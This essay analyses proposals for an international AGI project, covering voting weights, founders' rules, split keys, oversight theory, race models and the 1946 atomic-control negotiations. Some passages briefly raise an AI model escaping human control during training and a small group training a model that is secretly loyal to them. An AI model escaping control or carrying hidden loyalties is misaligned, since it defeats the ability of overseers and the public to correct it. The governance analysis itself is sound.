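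The draft contains no duty to publish safety research. Companies would still build models below the threshold and would need good methods for monitoring them, but the organisation could keep its methods secret or charge for them. Members would also share its profits in proportion to their investment, so the governments voting on whether a model was ready for sale would earn money from selling it. A laboratory dependent on licence fees would have the same conflict of interest.

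#### How the votes add up

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and non-founders could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions and lets the United States run the project from day to day, to make American participation more likely. The two-thirds rule for major decisions is supposed to protect the other countries.

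If companies buy the whole 23%, however, the voting equity is 52 + 15 + 10 = 77, because their shares carry no votes. The United States then has 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It could release a model, transfer the technology to an American company, or amend the treaty without the support of any other country. It could also do so before any of the 23% was sold, as long as unsold shares carry no votes.

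The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever the voting equity is 78 points or less, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. If the reserved 10% carries votes, other countries can end American control of major decisions by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points. However, MacAskill lists influence over decisions as something members get beyond the benefits given to non-members in good standing, which suggests that the non-members' shares carry no votes. If none of the 10% carries votes, the American share of the votes starts at 52/67, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points.

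| Does the reserved 10% vote? | How much of the 23% do countries buy? | Voting equity | US share of votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Yes | All | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| No | None | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| No | All | 90 | 57.8% | No |

The United States might also be able to prevent other countries from buying enough shares. A country with two-thirds of the votes can make major decisions, including excluding a willing member, so it could turn away governments and leave the shares to companies.

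The plan, as MacAskill summarizes it, guards against this by requiring major decisions to have the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders could block a decision. The founder requirement works in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on who buys shares. The weighted vote mainly protects the United States, which always has more than the third of the votes it needs to block a decision.

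However, the draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. If governments signed that text, they would lose the only voting rule that reliably limits American power. The treaty should include the rule, and changing it should require the agreement of the same six founders.

#### Split keys and kill switches

Two technical safeguards are also in the summary but not in the treaty text. If it proved feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five, use its value at zero as the key, and give each founder the value at a different point. Six points are enough to work out the polynomial and therefore the key. Five points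 tell their holders nothing, because for every possible key there is a polynomial that passes through all five. (The real calculation uses arithmetic with a finite set of numbers.)

This would protect stored weights very well, but computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so once six founders had unlocked a model, the American government could seize a data centre where it was running.

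The kill switches are meant for that situation, and would let leaders of all the founding countries shut down the data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, in the newsletter version, says in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". As a milder alternative, each founding country could own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would reduce what a government could seize, but it would leave the American chips running. Neither measure can replace a voting rule, because a country that disagreed about the release of one model would probably not want to shut down the whole project.

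### Keeping companies in charge of more of the work

Two other proposals start from existing institutions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading Western companies. The partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and got different levels of access in return.

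Belfield thinks the American government would probably reject voting or consensus, since it could be outvoted or the project could get stuck. Instead, it would consult its partners and then decide. The partners' influence would come from what they could withhold, such as money or chip-making equipment from the Netherlands. The partnership would buy new chips and train a new model every one or two years, so allies would have regular chances to use that influence. They could also threaten to start a rival project without the United States, but Belfield doubts that this threat would be fully credible, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American defence. In practice, this arrangement may differ little from MacAskill's treaty without the founders' rule, since the United States would decide in both cases, though Belfield is more open about this.

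He would not ban private frontier development. If a pilot project went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Companies could join the partnership, build on its models, or make smaller ones of their own. Frontier development would go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

The partnership could release a model by selling access from a central service. It could also transfer the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access themselves. Belfield compares this transfer to a central plant enriching uranium and sending it to power stations. An international inspectorate would check that licence holders did not copy the model or retrain it to do dangerous things. Customers could choose between suppliers, but each extra site holding the weights would be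 another place they could be stolen from. Belfield says a safe project deploys nothing until rigorous testing has shown it to be safe, but he does not describe the test.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, the American government could license only that company to build AGI and allow it to buy its competitors. The company would choose what to sell, and the government could block an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards. Other governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, and regulate sales in their own countries, but they would have no vote on a release itself.

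The main argument for this model is that American law protects foreign shareholders better than treaty partners. The United States broke off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 despite a wartime agreement, and in American courts a later act of Congress overrides even a ratified treaty. But the American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom acknowledges that the government has sometimes frozen foreign assets during security crises.

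This protects investors better than it protects countries that want control. In one of Bostrom's examples, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux Nation about $100 million in 1980 for land that the United States had seized in violation of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, a country that bought shares to have a say over dangerous AI would gain little from compensation after the government had taken over the company.

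The public could also own most of the company without controlling it. Bostrom illustrates his plan with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes each. If the public held 99% of the shares, all in the bottom class, and founders and other key parties held the remaining 1%, all in the top class, they would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the public, or 91% of the total. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting power should ideally be spread widely too. But a company's existing owners would have to agree to that.

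The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *AI #132 Part 2*, mocked the proposal as a long route back to the status quo. Bostrom accepts that it is close to the status quo and considers this an advantage, because the model could start immediately, with private money and without a treaty. That is a fair reply to the charge of unoriginality, but the model adds little to existing control over releases, since a profit-seeking company and its home government would still make the decision.

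### The concentration of power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues against merging the leading projects. Staff at competing developers can recognise malpractice at rival firms and have a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes developers to sell good models early and cheaply, whereas a monopolist could keep the best ones for itself. A single project would be closer to the American government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A small group could also more easily train a model that was secretly loyal to them, because few outsiders would have the expertise to find out. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

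Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme version of the worry, in which AGI quickly leads to systems far more capable than people. The first project to build AGI could then gain such a technological and military advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. This depends on progress being both fast and concentrated in one place, and nobody knows whether it would be. MacAskill has since come to expect a milder acceleration, and in the newsletter version he gives this as one reason he has become more hesitant about an international project.

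Belfield replies that power is already concentrated. When he wrote, only four or five of the largest technology companies and their partners could afford to work at the frontier, and rising costs might exclude even some of them. Moving to a single project would therefore be a smaller change, but it would still remove every competitor that could expose wrongdoing.

International control is a better reply. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, which they could not do in a purely American project. But they would need real power to do so, and the founders' rule and a divided key would give them some. Under the current draft treaty, the country they were trying to restrain could outvote them.

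MacAskill also makes the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline helps if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, the project could be too powerful by then for anyone to make it renegotiate. Hadshar and Davidson raise the same problem for checks and balances in general, asking what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

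They do suggest ways to limit the damage. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, much as in Belfield's plan, and the law could restrict the project's right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media. They add that such limits are easier to reverse than competition, because competing companies must attract customers to survive, while a monopolist's good conduct depends only on policy.

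Another option is to narrow the monopoly. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would keep most of their business, and outsiders would have strong AI of their own. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically possible. One reason for doubt is that the programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful to engineers also make it useful to AI researchers.

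AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes a nearly opposite arrangement, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies reach the frontier. No single developer could dominate, and outsiders could check everyone's work. However, dual-use methods would also be public, so safety would depend on stopping people from using them rather than from learning them.

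### Exempting one developer from the ban

A more basic objection applies to MAGIC and to any treaty like it. These treaties would ban large training runs because nobody, including an international body, knows how to build very advanced AI safely. If the limit is so low that models just above it are harmless, countries will want to build those models themselves. If models above it might escape human control, an escape would be just as harmful whoever had trained them. An outright ban is also easier to defend in public than a ban with one exception.

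Defenders can answer, using Brundage's argument about large leads, that a monopoly has time to slow down because nobody is close enough to overtake it. Hausenloy and colleagues would require MAGIC to stop whenever it could not prove its systems safe. MacAskill adds that a pause is most valuable when AI systems can do research, because far more safety work will then be possible. He thinks people could control or pay such systems while they were only about as capable as humans, even if imperfectly aligned. If he is wrong, the project would depend on systems it could not control for its research on making stronger ones controllable.

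A shared limit could also give developers time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for limits that AI companies would agree among themselves, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would require no body exempt from the limits, but rivals would have to trust each other or submit to inspection, and each would still gain by going slightly faster than the rest.

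MacAskill's plan would also bring AGI sooner, which he accepts. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far ahead and be able to slow down later. This would use up some of the time the plan is meant to create, so the gamble is reasonable only if the project does slow down.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules that would make this more likely. They are meant for a US government project, but an international body could adopt most of them. Leaders would decide in advance what level of risk would require work to stop, and developers would have to present a safety case before each new stage. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A team separate from the one managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe, and a board of technical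 experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model or any expansion of what an existing one is allowed to do. The leadership would remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence showed that nobody could do it safely.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board power over training because a model can do harm before its release. Someone could steal it, or it could escape during training or while only the project's own staff were using it. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not training one, which is a serious gap. Unless the scaling policy said otherwise, the United States could use its simple majority to order the training of the next, more dangerous model, and the other founders would get a vote only when the organisation wanted to deploy it. Training above a set level and use by the project's own staff should require the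 same approval as a release, which is two-thirds of votes and six founders.

Even these rules would not guarantee that the project stopped when it should. Its members would have spent enormous sums and would expect a return. They might also face a competitor, because the founding group leaves out China, which MacAskill would encourage to join later. If China built its own frontier models instead, the project would be in a race and would lose the main reason it could wait.

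The case for exempting a single international developer from a moratorium on advanced AI depends on all other developers obeying the moratorium, and on people who do not share in the profits having the power to refuse the next training run. If either condition fails, a ban without exceptions would be safer, although the world would go without whatever the most advanced systems could have provided.

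## What formal theory says about drift and about sharing safety results

The power to refuse the next training run is useful to governments only if they know what the run involves, and the project's scientists will know more about it than governments do. Political scientists treat this gap in knowledge as a problem of delegation. Game theorists have separately studied how rival developers behave when cutting corners helps them win, and how they respond when the technology becomes safer.

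### Governments and their experts

In delegation theory, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. The governments behind a joint laboratory would be the principals and the laboratory their agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define agency slack as independent action by the agent that the principal doesn't want. The agent may shirk, doing less work than it could, or it may shift policy towards its own preferences, which they call slippage. Mission drift is slippage if it starts with the laboratory's staff, but it involves no slack if the governments order a new purpose and the staff obey.

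Detailed rules would reduce slack, but nobody can write them for making a discovery. Governments would have to set the goal, leave the method to the scientists, and rely on choosing the right staff, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. These controls are expensive, and Hawkins and colleagues count their cost as part of what a principal loses by delegating. The arrangement with the smallest total loss therefore usually tolerates some slack.

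*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself inspects a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and steps in when they do. Fire alarms take less work for Congress because the people affected do most of the watching, so a legislature that rarely inspects agencies may still control them.

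That argument is weaker for a laboratory. A farmer knows when an agency has refused him a subsidy, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory could tell that it had skipped a safety test. Governments that relied on complaints would also mostly hear reasons to release more. A company that failed to get a licence would have the money, expertise and motive to protest that the release rule was too strict, but nobody would have a similar stake in protesting that it was too loose until something went wrong.

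Patrols could correct this, even if inspectors checked only part of the work. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 safety tests before a release, and four are faulty. If outside experts repeat ten of the tests, chosen at random, they have about a 70% chance of picking at least one faulty test. They would need enough access to repeat the test and enough skill to recognise the fault. Staff could provide the most useful fire alarm because they can judge the work, but they would need a way to reach the governments without going through the director.

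Oversight of experts does not always fail. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute between scholars who assume that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to stop them. For a laboratory, the success of oversight would depend on whether governments had another source of information that they could understand and had reason to believe. They would have little reason to believe a company with a pending licence application.

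### When governments disagree

A laboratory would answer to several governments. Hawkins and colleagues argue that states are less likely to delegate when their aims differ more, or when voting rules do not reflect their power. The first point supports starting with a small group of like-minded countries. The second is a problem for MacAskill's founders' rule, which would give the United States much less power than its investment suggests.

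Once the laboratory exists, disagreement among its member governments protects its staff from interference. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) distinguishes multiple principals, each of which can instruct the agent separately, from a collective principal, whose members must first agree among themselves. Most international organisations have a collective principal. Tierney's case is the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, who answered to the Security Council. They set up an intelligence analysis unit although the United States objected, and in 1995 they set up a unit to uncover concealment although Russia objected. When France and Russia complained in 1998 that inspections were too aggressive, the inspectors continued, because only the Council as a whole could change their orders and its permanent members disagreed.

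Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier written that the inspectors had little autonomy because the United States and other Council members constantly pressured them. Tierney's later account gives more weight to the formal rules, and the inspectors' record supports him, though it is one case. The mandate did not keep out spies, however. Tierney reports credible evidence that American intelligence officers travelled with the inspectors and planted listening devices.

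The same protection would help a director who was abandoning the mission. Suppose nine governments each want a laboratory to spend a different share of its budget on safety research, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, and six must agree to overrule the director. If the director lets the share fall from 60% to 40%, only five governments want it higher, so they can't overrule him or her. With a simple majority, those five could raise it to 50%. Under unanimity, the share could fall from 90% to 10% and the governments could never agree to reverse it.

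A high threshold therefore protects the mission well against governments but poorly against staff. The charter could set different thresholds for different decisions. Changing the mission should need a large majority, while a minority of governments should be able to order an audit or suspend a project for a few months. Permission for dangerous work could also expire unless governments renewed it, so that a deadlock stopped the work instead of letting it continue. The expiry rule would give more power to a country trying to hold the laboratory back for its own advantage, which is a reason not to apply it to ordinary safety research.

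Companies would not be principals, because they could not revoke the laboratory's authority, but they could lobby the governments or influence the staff directly. Tierney warns that delegation models predict badly when an organisation mainly responds to outsiders such as commercial banks. A laboratory that got a third of its budget from licences could end up responding mainly to companies, even if its voting rules were excellent.

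### Drift without bad faith

To apply delegation theory, analysts must specify what the agent wants, which is hard when the agent is an organisation whose purpose governments defined. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, reject the idea that officials want bigger budgets and more territory, noting that many NATO officials opposed NATO's expansion. In their view, international organisations have power because they have expertise and appear neutral. The routines and specialisation that make them competent can also lead them away from their goals.

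They describe five ways this happens. One is that procedures become goals. The UN came to treat elections as the sign of a successful peace operation, and held some that its own officials thought premature. A safety laboratory might similarly come to define a safe model as one that passes a set of tests. Another is that experts apply a general remedy where it does not fit, as critics accused the International Monetary Fund of doing in the Asian financial crisis. Tests designed for a model that answers questions might miss failures that occur when the model works alone for a week.

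The third, the normalisation of deviance, comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Officials make a small, carefully considered exception to a rule, nothing bad happens, and the exception gradually becomes the rule. Barnett and Finnemore's international example is the UN refugee agency, which before 1980 insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and safely. Over the years it weighed those conditions against other aims, such as building peace, and involuntary returns became more frequent. Staff who join late in such a process may not know that anyone ever considered the practice risky.

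The fourth is insulation from feedback, which is worse when staff share the same training and outsiders cannot easily measure success. The last is conflict between departments with different outlooks. At the refugee agency, lawyers defended refugees' rights, while regional offices were more willing to accept risky returns that might help a peace agreement. A laboratory's testers and its licensing office could easily disagree in the same way.

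Barnett and Finnemore expect vague missions, weak feedback and strong professional cultures to make these problems worse, and a safety laboratory would probably have all three. Its feedback would be especially weak, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that its methods work or that it was lucky. Barnett and Finnemore rely on illustrative cases, which cannot show how often drift occurs. But the cases suggest that replacing a dishonest director would often leave the cause in place. Gradual change would be easier to notice if the laboratory had written release standards, kept a public record of every exception, and gave each exception an expiry date.

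### Racing to finish first

Even a laboratory that kept to its mission would be releasing results to competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such competition, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

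A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an additional disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

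s = μ / (en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

With five teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, safety is 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If mergers reduce the five teams to three, the chance falls to 33%. If five teams remain but enmity halves, it falls to 20%. A joint project could somewhat reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and sharing discoveries to build trust.

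The model also suggests which safety research is most valuable. A method that halves the slowdown from precautions has the same effect as doubling μ, because skill then matters more than recklessness. In the example with five teams and full enmity, this reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Methods that reduce this slowdown are therefore excellent candidates for wide release.

Information about rivals is riskier. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at about 67% if all teams' capabilities are public. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information is on balance less risky than private information, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely. States compete less when they learn they are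 far apart, but sharply reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. A joint laboratory that tested models from several countries could reduce this danger by publishing whether each model met the safety standard and withholding its capability scores.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose how safe to be, but no new technique makes the most powerful AI itself less dangerous. If one did, developers might use that AI more often, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose each deployment of a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A new technique is released that cuts the chance to 5%, and companies then make three deployments for every one they would have made before. If the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in three is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, compared with 10% for the single deployment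 without the technique.

The two risks are equal when k deployments with the technique are as likely to avoid disaster as one without it:

0.95^k = 0.90, so k = ln 0.90 / ln 0.95 ≈ 2.05.

The laboratory could therefore let deployments double but not triple. Doubling them would bring the total risk to 9.75%. The ratio is the same for larger numbers, so 100 deployments before the release would be as risky as about 205 after it. A technique that cut the risk per deployment from 10% to 1% would allow about 10.5 times as many deployments for the same total risk.

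This result depends on copies failing independently. If every copy had the same hidden flaw and all failed together, the chance of a disaster would stay at 5% however many copies companies deployed, although the damage could be greater. More deployments also bring more benefits, so equal risk is not the only sensible limit. But the calculation shows that, to judge a release, a laboratory needs both technical tests and either a forecast of how much deployment will increase or a licence that caps the increase.

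*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this behaviour in a race between two states. Each state gains knowledge at random intervals. In each period it can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Knowledge makes stronger versions possible and existing versions safer.

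In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a chance of disaster just above 17%, the state that is behind does not deploy. If research lowers the chance to just below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements then reduce the total risk, because neither state can become any less cautious.

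Small safety gains are therefore most likely to backfire when developers are still holding back their riskiest systems, and more likely to help when rivals are so hostile that they are already deploying them. This is a concern for a laboratory that plans to share only with friendly countries, because developers there have more room to become less cautious.

Helping a weaker state catch up has similarly mixed effects. A capable state that is behind a bitter rival may cut corners on safety because it can't win otherwise, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

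People in a laboratory experiment also responded to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices, not just their attitudes to risk. But participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could harm everyone.

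None of these models can estimate the chance of an AI disaster. Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and real developers, unlike the states in Stafford and colleagues' model, do not know their own probability of disaster. Those states also choose the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals may fail to find. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a single decisive moment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risks make racing contrary to a country's own interest. This disputes a more basic assumption, common among advocates of racing, that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a laboratory could reduce racing just by giving governments better evidence of the danger.

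### Sharing in return for restraint

A release rule could also attach conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leading state that shares some discoveries with a lagging state if that state gives up the most dangerous research. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

In their model, cash works less well than shared knowledge. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the other state can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The other state foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. This gives countries outside MacAskill's project a reason to value access to technology above a promised share of the profits. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring,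 but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

The shared results would have to be useful without being dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint research could give a rival a particular advantage or expose sensitive information about other technology. A laboratory could begin by sharing methods for checking compliance, which every member needs to trust the others, and withhold methods that mainly make models more capable.

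Warnings about danger can have the same problem. A developer that publishes proof of a hazard helps others defend against it, but also shows competitors that a line of research is working. In the model from *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the most advanced developers withhold true findings more often because they have the most to lose if rivals speed up. Paying developers to publish brings out more warnings, but also makes rivals pursue the research behind each one harder. A confidential channel with the same reward reduces this pursuit because it gives advanced developers another way to report. A joint laboratory could run such a channel, but developers would have little reason to use it if member governments could pass the reports to their own companies.

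## Case histories of international control over dangerous technology

Governments have previously had to decide who may work with a technology that is both useful and dangerous. In 1946 they negotiated over an international atomic authority and failed to agree. A European uranium company, the World Health Organization's smallpox programme and the US Atomic Energy Commission were set up, and their histories show how similar rules worked in practice.

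### The atomic authority proposed in 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan for the control of atomic energy. Most of the work was done by five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their leader, David Lilienthal, who had run a public power authority. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run all the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the remaining atomic work, some of it under licence. The MAGIC proposal of 2023 divides AI development in much the same way.

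The consultants had started by looking for a system of inspection. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that they concluded inspectors could not be the main safeguard while countries ran their own atomic industries. An enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, any plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The same reasoning supports a ban on large AI training runs, but less strongly, because companies would keep large data centres for lawful work and inspectors would still have to find out what the chips inside were doing.

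The Authority would also develop atomic power itself. The consultants thought that good scientists would not join a police force, and that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected. They expected that engineers who visited a licensed power plant as advisers would learn more about it than formal inspectors would.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international atomic authority with plants and stockpiles in many countries. A government that seized the ones on its own territory would gain little, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. According to the report, it would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. A government that seized a trained AI model, however, could start using it almost at once.

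#### What counted as safe

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. An activity was safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, even with little supervision and regardless of what its operators wanted.

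Radioactive tracers for medicine and research passed this test easily, as did small research reactors, which would contain and produce too little bomb material to matter. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats large power reactors as a marginal case. Countries and companies could run them on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs, if the Authority supervised their design and operation. The consultants estimated that an owner would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. Making the fuel would generate about as much power in the Authority's dangerous plants as the safe reactors produced, so roughly half of a large atomic power industry would stay under international monopoly.

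This release rule was strict in the right way, because it depended on what an owner could do with a reactor and gave no weight to promises. The Authority would also lease the fuel instead of selling it, and because reactors use up their fuel, it could refuse to resupply an owner who broke the terms. An AI laboratory that sold access to a model on its own computers could similarly cut off customers who broke its terms, but it would lose that power if it published the weights.

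In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants expected discoveries to change which activities were safe and which were dangerous, and they wanted the Authority to do enough research to notice first. They did not settle who would reclassify an activity, and they raised but left for later the question of how the Authority could withdraw one that countries were already carrying out. A country might already depend on the power stations involved, so a workable licence would need to include the terms for ending it.

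#### Denatured fuel

Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element, such as uranium-235 with uranium-238. The two isotopes differ in atomic weight but have nearly the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. Anyone who wanted the bomb material back would need an enrichment plant.

The public could not judge denaturing because the technical evidence was secret, and many people overestimated the protection it offered. In April 1946, twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, issued a correction, which appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists, including Oppenheimer, wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, and that in some cases it would make a bomb much less effective without ruling one out. They estimated that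 a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material, but cautioned against counting on even one year if the country might already have a plant.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe denaturing as technically impossible. That is right for plutonium, since weapon designers can use almost any mixture of isotopes that a power reactor produces, but too strong for uranium. Most of today's power stations use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb directly from that.

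Dilution still protects less than the percentages suggest. Producing a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work, by the standard formula and with waste that contains 0.3% uranium-235. The first 128 or so bring the uranium to 4%, so a country with a stock of 4% fuel and an enrichment plant has only about a third of the work left. Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests has a similar weakness, because someone who has the weights may be able to remove the refusals for far less than the model cost to build.

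#### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority, its licences and its monopoly on the most dangerous work. But it gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vaguer term than ownership, which left room for private mines. Mining companies had lobbied Baruch for this. He also told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

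Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment. Their system would have alerted other countries early to a violation and left them to decide what to do. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto a penalty, so he asked them to give up the veto in these cases. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

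The clause on the veto was also less important than it seemed. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of how the Council voted. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this argument, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it. A voting rule can stop an AI laboratory from releasing a model, because the laboratory works for those who vote, but it has much less effect on a powerful government that no longer wants to obey the treaty.

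#### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while an early survey of uranium deposits would give foreigners access to Soviet territory. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both immediately. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up supervision later, with the veto intact. Under this plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check what the Soviet Union was building.

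In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its refusal to support the plan was enough to stop it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

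The Soviet leadership may never have wanted an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he followed the talks closely and in November approved a call for permanent international inspection. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it.

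American support was weak too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had admitted that its plan would speed up the loss of the American nuclear monopoly. The United States was sending most of its army home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet forces in Europe. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, guessed that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, while two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, guessed three or four. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

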